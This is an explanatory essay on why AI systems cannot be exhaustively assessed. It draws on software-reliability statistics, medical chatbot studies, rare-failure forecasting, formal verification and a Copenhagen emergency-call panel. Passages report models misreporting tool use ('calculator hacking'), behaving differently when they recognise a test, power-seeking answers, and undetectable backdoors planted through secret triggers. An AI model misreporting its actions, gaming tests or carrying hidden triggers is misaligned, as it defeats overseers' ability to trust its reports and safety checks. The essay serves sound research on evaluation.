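# The limits of expert assessment of AI systems, and what can stand in for a complete review

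## What a complete expert assessment would have to cover

Experts who assess an artificial intelligence (AI) system try to find out what it can do, how it tends to behave and what harm its use might cause. The companies that build these systems do much of this work themselves. Evaluators from outside those companies, including government institutes, universities, non-profit organisations and consultancies, do some of it too. Other industries have had outside scrutiny for much longer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that approval of medicines before sale became compulsory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed more than 100 people, and that some aircraft certification dates from a 1926 law. Outside assessment of AI is recent and largely voluntary. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a document, unveiled by President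 Trump, that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

In a complete expert assessment, qualified people would examine every behaviour, use, kind of harm and version of a system that matters to its safety. Restricting the assessment to what matters excludes trivia, but it is difficult because somebody has to decide which behaviours matter before anyone has seen them all.

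### The basic terms, and a chatbot that gives medical advice

A chatbot that tells people whether a headache can wait until morning, for example, is built on an AI model, which is the trained network without the software, tools and settings around it. The AI system includes the model, the company's instructions to it, the filters that screen questions and answers, any tools it can use, such as web search, and the circumstances in which people use it, such as a worried parent typing at two in the morning.

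An evaluation is a test or study that measures what a system can do or tends to do, such as giving the chatbot a hundred case histories and asking doctors to mark its answers. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims and practices against stated standards. An auditor might check whether the company tested the chatbot on patients, as it says it did, and how it handles complaints. Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about the system is true, for example that the chatbot tells people with signs of a stroke to go to hospital. The term also covers the work that produces this confidence. A high test score gives little assurance if the test questions are nothing like what patients type.

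The difference between model and system can be very large. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study with 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants then worked through the scenarios with either one of three large language models (LLMs), the kind behind most chatbots, or whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent, which was worse than the control group, who mostly relied on internet search or their own knowledge.

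In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out part of what the model needed. When a model did mention a relevant condition, the participant often failed to include it in the final answer. Neither examination questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures well. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, so the percentages don't show how current products would perform. But the gap arises when a person and a model work together, so nobody could have found it by examining the model alone. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told the University of Oxford (2026) that standardised tests cannot by themselves establish whether such systems are safe for the public, and compared the testing they need with clinical trials of new medicines.

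### What "complete" would have to span

Most obviously, a complete assessment would have to cover the range of inputs a system can receive and how it behaves in response. A language model processes text in small pieces. With a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible messages twenty pieces long, far more than anyone could ever try. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and similar messages usually draw similar answers, so testers sample. Sampling works less well than one might hope because similar messages can also draw very different answers. In a study by Bean and colleagues, two participants used very similar words to describe the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

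A complete assessment would have to cover the different settings in which a system is used, which multiplies the number of tests. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 clinical scenarios and ran each under 16 conditions, varying factors such as the patient's race, gender and lack of insurance, for a total of 960 interactions (TechBriefly, 2026). Repeating this in ten languages and on five versions of the product would take 48,000 interactions. In 52 per cent of the cases that clinicians regarded as emergencies, the chatbot did not send the user to an emergency room (Healthcare Brew, 2026). OpenAI had said that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". But Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, pointed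 to the need for such tools where access to healthcare is limited, and people there may well use them for diagnosis or treatment, which an assessment of intended uses alone would miss.

A third dimension is the kind of harm. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories for audits of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art. For the medical chatbot, intentional misuse might be a request for help in poisoning someone, unintended behaviour might be a wrong answer about chest pain, and an information security failure might be a leak of patients' conversations. The fourth category, emergent social phenomena, covers harms that arise from people's relationship with the system, such as a lonely user's emotional dependence on it. Brundage and colleagues compared the categories with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The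 categories covered every incident except those outside frontier AI, such as ones involving self-driving cars, and those without very significant harm. They deliberately left out some harms, including the slow loss of skill in people who hand their analytical work to machines. Excluding such harms is a reasonable way to limit an audit, but a complete assessment would have to include them.

Ease of measurement also affects what gets examined. Several speakers complained of this at a June 2024 workshop, according to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). Alex Givens, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, gave the example of New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires audits for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. She said that when advocates asked why the law left out disability, they were told that disability discrimination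 would be too hard to measure.

A complete assessment would also have to cover the system's versions and configurations. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should apply only within a stated "evaluation boundary". The boundary specifies, among other things, the version, its permitted uses, its users, the outside tools that influence it and what the evaluators left out. On this view, a favourable finding about the chatbot in an English clinic would not apply to a pharmacy chain in another country, or to next month's model in the same clinic.

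A complete assessment would also have to cover the developer's own practices, including who decides on a release, how staff respond to incidents, and what the company runs on its computers that outsiders never see. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the task of confirming that a company has shown its auditors every relevant system, training run and decision process. Auditors can inspect the documents a company hands over, but it is much harder to establish that there are no others.

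A complete assessment would have to continue indefinitely, because everything it covers changes over time, and at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest deep reviews of governance once or twice a year, extra reviews when a company releases a model or has an incident, and continuous automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest.

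### Four abstraction errors

An examiner can be right about a part and still be wrong about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four common forms.

*Portfolio blindness* is the mistake of examining only the most visible product. A developer usually has many models and systems, including research versions, previews for business partners, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public gets. Suppose auditors find the public medical chatbot well controlled while a hospital group is trying out a preview with weaker filters. Their finding is accurate, but it will mislead a reader who takes it as a verdict on the company.

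*Configuration drift* is change to the system around a model after the review. The model may stay the same while the company gives it a new search tool, relaxes a filter or sends some users' questions to a cheaper model at busy hours. If the auditors relied partly on a filter for questions about drug doses, and the company later relaxes it, their report no longer accurately describes the chatbot.

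Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system, a problem Brundage and colleagues call *non-compositional safety and security*. For example, a symptom checker may give sensible provisional guesses, and a booking program may reliably carry out the instructions it receives. If the two are connected, the booking program may cancel an urgent appointment because of a guess, a risk that testing each part separately can miss. Component tests can also overstate a system's risk, because strong controls around a model with worrying tendencies may keep the risk low.

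*Boundary mismatch* concerns security. A company may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) on poorly guarded internal machines. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and they think other thefts have likely never become public.

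Brundage and colleagues propose making the whole company the main unit of analysis. Kalkar and colleagues instead want findings to apply to a defined service or decision process, and object to general verdicts on a developer, model family or brand. They disagree less than this suggests, because Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk settings need their own assessments, and Kalkar and colleagues want developers to share information with whoever assesses a system in use. A complete assessment would have to cover both the company that makes a medical model, for example, and the clinic that relies on it.

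### Who would have to take part

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), a work on auditing how well AI systems hold up under difficult conditions, lists skills that an audit may require: machine learning, software engineering, cybersecurity, statistics, law or policy, auditing, and knowledge of the field where the system is used. Kalkar and colleagues add interviewing, controlled experiments and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Assessing the medical chatbot would require emergency physicians, and probably also someone who knows how frightened patients describe their symptoms.

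Some of the necessary knowledge comes from people without a professional title. Stakeholders, meaning anyone who builds, uses, regulates or is affected by a system, notice things that specialists overlook. Kalkar and colleagues cite a framework for testing accessibility that puts people with disabilities on the red team and tests AI tools in homes and workplaces. Domain experts also need to join before the questions are chosen, because a physician who only marks the answers cannot fix a poor set of questions. At the National Academies workshop, Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that evaluators often leave domain experts out when they decide what to measure, and that misleading evaluations result.

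No single person has all this knowledge. The physician can tell a migraine from a bleed but needs the security engineer to judge whether the weights are secure. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues would license evaluating organisations for defined categories of work. An organisation qualified to assess AI tutors in classrooms would have no automatic right to assess cyber capabilities. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the combined result. When auditors lack a skill altogether, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* asks them to state how the gap limits their conclusions.

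### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who say that experts cannot fully assess AI may mean that a full assessment is impossible in principle, that it would take too many resources in practice, or that they lack something they need to make a sound decision. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

In a late 2026 post about measuring alignment, the degree to which a model behaves as people intend, OpenAI wrote that it is "not possible to test this exhaustively", because nobody can put a model in every environment it might meet. The company relies instead on proxies, meaning evaluations and observations in narrower settings. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a model released that September, similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood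 Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test. These limits on testing do not by themselves rule out every other route to complete knowledge. A mathematical proof, for example, can cover infinitely many cases that no one could try one by one, though whether such a route exists for large AI models is a separate question.

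Brundage and colleagues are more optimistic, but about better audits rather than exhaustive testing, so their view is compatible with OpenAI's. They hold that much stronger audits are "both achievable and urgently needed", and point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under controlled terms. They grade audits by the confidence that each supports. Their rough cost estimates run from $300,000–$600,000 for a limited audit of one system to several million dollars a year for continuous oversight of a company. Writing in January 2026, they thought that the two most demanding grades might become feasible in early and late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, so they have both first-hand knowledge and an interest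 in the answer. They do not promise completeness, since even their highest grade would miss wholly novel ways of evading the auditors.

Neither view settles how much a particular decision requires. Kalkar and colleagues say that not every AI tool needs independent verification, and that the same model may warrant it for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails. A clinic that wants its chatbot to give out opening hours can decide on very little evidence. It needs far more before letting the chatbot answer questions about chest pain, though how much more is less clear. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research told the National Academies workshop that some information about a potentially significant risk is far better than none. That is a good reason to run an incomplete evaluation, but the result may still not be enough to justify letting the chatbot answer those questions.

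## Flight-control software: how much testing a rare failure demands

Aircraft engineers had to decide how much evidence a dangerous decision requires long before chatbots were used in clinics. American guidance for civil airliners asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation, although the figure excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a system that just meets this target has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner carries many such systems. They saw no good reason to exempt software from a requirement that applied to everything else on board, but nobody could check whether software met it.

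### Why the tests take too long

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a slightly stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that meets this target fails on average once in about ten billion hours, so one copy on a test bench would take an average of 1,141,550 years to produce its first failure. Ten copies would take 114,155 years, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. These systems are so expensive that test budgets rarely cover more than ten copies.

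Engineers fix the bugs they find, so perhaps they could project a program's improvement forward instead of waiting. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. At that rate, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

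Testing finds frequent bugs before rare ones, so each fix takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units during debugging. The total testing time rose much faster, from 22 times the estimated mean to 71 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

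### The rule of three and its Bayesian version

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials do not influence one another, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. A system that fails on average once in 100 trials has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 in a row. After 300 clean trials, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all.

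For any other number of trials *n*, the bound is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each hour of flight counts as a trial, a bound of one in a billion requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

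Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, in which the tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe the starting belief: how low the tester already thinks the rate is, and how firmly. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

((*b* + *t*<sub>0</sub>) / (*b* + *t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*))<sup>a</sup>.

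For a tester who starts with no knowledge of the software's reliability, the chance that it will run another *t* hours without failure after *t*<sub>0</sub> failure-free hours reduces to *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). This equals one half when *t* = *t*<sub>0</sub>, so a thousand failure-free hours give an even chance of another thousand, and the tester would need a billion to have an even chance of another billion.

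The formula also shows how much the result depends on the starting belief. If *a* = 1, the median time to the next failure is *b* + *t*<sub>0</sub>. To reach a median of a million hours after testing for 1,000 hours, the tester must have started with *b* = 999,000, so only a thousandth of the median comes from the test and the rest comes from the starting belief.

### Three hundred million answers

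The same arithmetic applies to a language model. Suppose a company wants to show that fewer than one in 100 million of its medical chatbot's answers are harmful. Even at that rate, a service that answers a billion messages a day could give up to ten harmful answers daily. By the rule of three, the company needs about 300 million trials without a harmful answer. If an expert spends five minutes on each, the review takes 25 million hours, or about 12,500 working years of 2,000 hours. A thousand full-time physicians would need twelve and a half years, and the company would have replaced the model many times by then. If they found a single harmful answer, the number of trials required for the same bound would rise to about 474 million.

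Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the company draws its test questions at random from the questions people will really ask. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Language models are very sensitive to differences in use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a question, with no intent to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. People who want a harmful answer will look for the wording that gets it, and the company can learn little about those attempts from a random sample of ordinary questions. Test results also stop representing real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises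 a test.

The trials must also be independent. If the company writes three million questions and produces 100 versions of each, and all versions of a question pass or fail together, its 300 million answers provide only as much information as three million. The bound is then one in a million, a hundred times weaker than the company thinks.

The physicians' verdicts may also be wrong. If they overlook half of the harmful answers, a clean record supports a bound only half as strict. If they wrongly condemn one safe answer in 10,000, they would raise 30,000 false alarms during the review, and someone would have to sort these from the three or so harmful answers that the target allows. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after two decades and noticed a similar shift in the testing of ordinary software. Cheap computers had made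 very long simulated tests feasible, so the number of trials mattered less, and engineers had more reason to worry about whether the simulated environment was right and whether the program that marked the results could be trusted.

### How far sampling goes

Companies can already run large numbers of realistic trials if software grades the results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take recent conversations from users who allow this, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. A second model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, the researchers run the same check on real traffic and compare the results.

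The study covered about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 92 per cent of comparable cases, compared with 54 per cent for predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Its rate estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, a concern Littlewood and Strigini raised in 2011.

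The method cannot reliably measure failures as rare as the hypothetical target of one in 100 million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages, which is 500 times more frequent. The company adds that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a run of one million.

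Prior knowledge can fill some of the gap. In the same experiment, Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a naive rule that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. Overall, the simulation did not beat this rule, because many rates had hardly changed. Where rates had changed by half or more, the simulation came closer than the rule in 8 of 11 categories. An old system's record is a good guide when the new system resembles it, but that is also when a safety reviewer has least to worry about.

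Littlewood and Strigini had made a more general version of this objection. Suppose a development method has produced *n* successful systems in *n* attempts, and the observer knew nothing about the method beforehand. The probability that the next attempt succeeds is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, there is still a one in twelve chance that the eleventh system falls short. Even this estimate assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and nobody had a way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

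### Looking for failures where they are likely

When failures are rare, testers can use importance sampling, which means looking where failures are more common and correcting for having done so. Angell and colleagues apply it to single questions. They first asked five open models 313 harmful questions once each, with each model set to give its most likely answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them. When they asked each question 10,000 times with some randomness in the replies, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the questions.

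Measuring this by asking each question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so the researchers made a less safe copy of each model by adding to its internal activity a pattern associated with harmful answers. The copy gives harmful answers more often, so each one counts for less. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful text, that text counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. Averaging these counts over enough samples gives an unbiased estimate for the original model. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain repetition needed.

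That is a real saving, but the testers need access to the model's internal workings, and they rely on another model to judge harm. A limited sample can also miss a type of failure that the unsafe copy seldom produces. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a related idea to benchmark questions that models almost always answer correctly. Its method learns which regions of the test contain the failures and samples more heavily there. The paper reports a relative standard error of about 1 per cent at error rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

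*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to estimate the probability of a rare failure, for testers who can only send messages and read replies. They send a batch of random prompts, keep those with the worst results, generate similar prompts, and again keep the worst. If they keep a tenth of the prompts in each of three rounds, the chance that a random prompt gives a result at least as bad as those remaining is about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. As few as 200 prompts were enough for an estimate. However, the random prompts are constructed mathematically and do not resemble what people type, so Eshra and colleagues offer the results as reference measures for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in real use. They tested the method on excessively long and repetitive answers, which waste computing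 power but are much easier to recognise than bad medical advice.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Another approach is to predict when a failure that does not appear in testing will occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a question that draws a safe answer today may have a small chance of drawing a dangerous one tomorrow. They call this chance the question's elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probability in a set of questions usually rises as the set grows, and they found that it does so in a regular way.

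To illustrate the regularity with invented numbers, suppose the worst of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 questions will have a probability of about 1 in 460 and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and extend the line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line under fairly general conditions.

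To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to draw out instructions. They measured how likely several Claude models were to produce a specific harmful text. They used 900 questions to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of test sizes, some as small as 100 questions, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers also forecast, with useful accuracy, how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

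A factor of ten either way is a wide margin, but it's much better than "no failures observed". The greater weakness is that Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, because they needed to check the forecasts and could not generate billions of questions. They think the trend would continue further, and it might. But the forecast rests on ten data points, and they tested no case in which the questions changed between test and use. They suggest running the forecasts continuously after release and using real traffic to correct them.

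### Driverless cars and the evidence from use

Cars are a useful test of evidence from operation, because driving produces many failures and police forces record them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to provide such evidence. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. This would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show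 that the injury rate was no higher.

The fleets have since grown. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 127 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of September 2025. It calculated that its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, had earlier estimated an 85 per cent reduction in a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo does the analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it because it uses crash reports that the company must file with the American road safety regulator.

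This is good evidence about serious injuries, and in 2016 it looked a long way off. The evidence about deaths was still thin. At the average human rate, one would expect 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-four chance of covering that distance without a death. The record also wasn't clean in the sense the rule requires, because in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. Whether this counts as a failure of the driverless car depends on how the analyst defines failure, and with so few deaths, that one decision changes the result.

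Waymo's experience supports Littlewood and Strigini more than it refutes them. They never denied that long operation could establish high reliability, only that anyone could know it beforehand. Waymo limited the early risk by starting with human safety drivers in a small area and expanding as its record grew. A chatbot company could do something similar, but it would learn more slowly because bad advice about chest pain is easier to miss than a crash.

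### What aviation relies on

The groups that wrote the aviation software standard examined ways to estimate the probability of software errors and found none trustworthy enough. The standard therefore sets no numerical target for that probability and instead prescribes a controlled process, with documents and checks at each stage. Littlewood and Strigini criticized this approach. As they read it, the standard's position was that regulators need a very low failure probability, cannot prove it, and so will adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification". In 2011 they still saw little hard evidence of how much the prescribed practices improve reliability.

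Other engineers drew different conclusions from the same mathematics. Some thought regulators were right to certify software without a numerical failure rate, since nobody can demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. Others wanted better practices but thought that assigning probabilities to design faults encouraged self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the two groups could settle their dispute only by asking which practices lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability.

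Aviation also relies on redundancy. Engineers install several computers and let them vote, so that one failure does no harm. This works well against worn-out components, which tend to fail at different times. In Butler and Finelli's example, three separately written programs each fail once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. No one would have to test for a rate that low, because engineers could establish each program's failure rate by testing and calculate the joint rate from those.

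But programmers make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard to handle correctly, so other programmers are more likely to mishandle a case that one programmer gets wrong. Butler and Finelli show how easily a tester could miss this. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal a joint failure, and the tester may conclude that the system is hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

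The same caution applies when a nurse checks the medical chatbot's answers. If she catches 99 harmful answers in 100, the model needs to meet a target of only one harmful answer in a million, and the expert review shrinks from 12,500 working years to 125. It shrinks by less if nurses miss the same harmful answers that the model's designers miss. British nuclear regulators dealt with this kind of uncertainty by barring plant designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever the test results. Designers had to find the rest of the protection elsewhere.

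Much of the remaining confidence comes from service experience. A manufacturer changes a trusted design a little, flies it for years, and changes it a little more. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle, provided that the changes are small and engineers understand how the parts interact. In large programs engineers often lack that understanding, and a fix may do as much harm as good. A long service record can also give false confidence. The American telephone network's switches reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Changes to AI models are usually bigger, since training a new model changes billions of numbers at once and nobody can list which behaviours have changed.

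### Proof instead of tests

A mathematical proof needs no trials, so the rule of three does not apply to it. But Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can formally verify a life-critical system only if they build it with verification in mind, and can analyse its reliability only if few parts interact. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it could not yet do so for any. It has since done so for seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a machine-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of code do what its specification requires. A large language model has no comparable specification, and training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that determine what it does.

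Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a way around this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that other people can check. People need not understand the AI model itself. If it proposes a treatment plan, for instance, the verifier could check the plan instead of the billions of numbers in the model.

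The usual objection is that the proof holds only for the world as the model describes it. Littlewood and Strigini had already made this point about ordinary software, noting that the real product and its environment may differ from their formal description. Bridge builders can allow for the difference by making everything stronger than the calculation requires, but software has no obvious equivalent. In the medical case, someone would have to write down how a human body responds to treatment and what counts as harm. A proof that the chatbot sends everyone with listed signs of a stroke to hospital does not cover a man who writes that his face feels funny, if the list doesn't include that description.

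Dalrymple and colleagues allow for an imperfect world model. It can include uncertainty about itself, and a cautious verifier can reject any action whose effects are unclear. That seems workable for a power grid or a chemical plant, where engineers already have good mathematical models. For open conversation, the verifier would have to either reject nearly everything or rely on a description that no one knows how to write. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the world people can describe well enough, which can't be settled by the mathematics of proof.

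Rice's theorem, from 1953, often appears in arguments that complete verification is impossible. It concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property. This rules out a universal safety checker. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, as the seL4 team did, or accept only programs that come with a proof. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a language model with a fixed limit on the length of its input and output, since one could in principle check its finite number of cases, although the computation required is an obstacle. It applies more directly to a system with unlimited memory and running time.

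The other result concerns sabotage through backdoors, hidden triggers that let whoever knows them change a model's output. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can make a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, respond to a secret mark that works like a digital signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an examiner who can only submit inputs has no feasible way to find one that triggers the backdoor. For certain simple kinds of model, they also proved that even an examiner who reads every number in the model cannot tell that the backdoor is there.

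They did not prove the stronger result for large language models, and their theorem does not address how often developers or intruders plant backdoors. It also does not rule out defences that work without finding the backdoor in the finished model, such as supervising training or altering the model afterwards so that a trigger no longer works. But it does expose a limit of the 300 million trials. The company's physicians could finish them all without a mistake and correctly conclude that ordinary patients almost never receive a harmful answer, while someone who knew the trigger could produce one on every attempt.

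## An emergency-call system in Copenhagen: bringing many kinds of expert together

Testing a system's accuracy, however extensively, does not show whether staff act on its warnings, whether the law allows its use, or whether the people it listens to would object. Such questions require different kinds of expertise. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) describes how about 30 people from medicine, law, philosophy, social science and computing tried to answer them together. They examined a tool that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. Other researchers had tested the same tool in a randomised trial, so the panel's findings can be compared with the trial's.

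### The tool and the panel

Fewer than one in ten people survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital, and the chance falls by about 10 per cent with every minute without chest compressions. The dispatcher who answers the call has to recognise the arrest quickly and tell the caller, often a relative, what to do. Arrests account for about one call in a hundred, and each of Copenhagen's roughly 65 dispatchers hears only 10 to 20 a year. The dispatchers were missing about a quarter of the arrests.

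Researchers at Copenhagen's emergency medical service commissioned a start-up to build a tool that turns the call into text and estimates, second by second, how likely a cardiac arrest is. The estimate rises if the caller confirms that the patient is unconscious, and if the caller then mentions blue lips, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher may act on it or ignore it. An earlier version also analysed background noise, because gasping is a strong sign of an arrest. But passing buses and chairs dragged across a floor sounded similar, so the developers restricted the tool to words. On recordings from 2014, the tool detected arrests after a median of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. It went into regular use in autumn 2020.

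The panel followed a procedure called Z-Inspection, which judges an AI system against ethics guidelines that a European Commission expert group published in 2019. The guidelines set seven requirements, including human oversight, fairness and accountability, but give little help with checking whether a system meets them. According to *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023), the procedure began when some computer scientists tried to apply the guidelines to a real system. They found that they could judge its technical properties but not its medical use or ethical implications, so they contacted people who could, and the group grew into an international network of researchers and practitioners.

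The Copenhagen team included cardiologists, public health researchers, ethicists, lawyers, engineers and patient representatives. It held four online workshops, with 23, 29, 23 and 8 participants (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022, *To explain or not to explain?*). The organisers excluded the start-up because of its possible conflict of interest. The team did not sign a non-disclosure agreement with the company, so it never saw the details of the model. But two of the researchers behind the tool, Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and Helle Collatz Christensen of the emergency medical service, took part and became co-authors of the assessment. Zicari and colleagues call the team independent and the exercise a self-assessment. Both descriptions are partly true, because most members had no stake in the tool but relied on Blomberg and Christensen, who did, for much of what they knew about it.

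### From worries to a list of issues

The panel began by writing out who is involved when people use the tool, what each of them wants, and what happens after an alert. These "socio-technical scenarios" include people who never use the tool. A patient's family, for example, wants to know that everyone did everything possible, and may look for someone to hold responsible if the patient dies.

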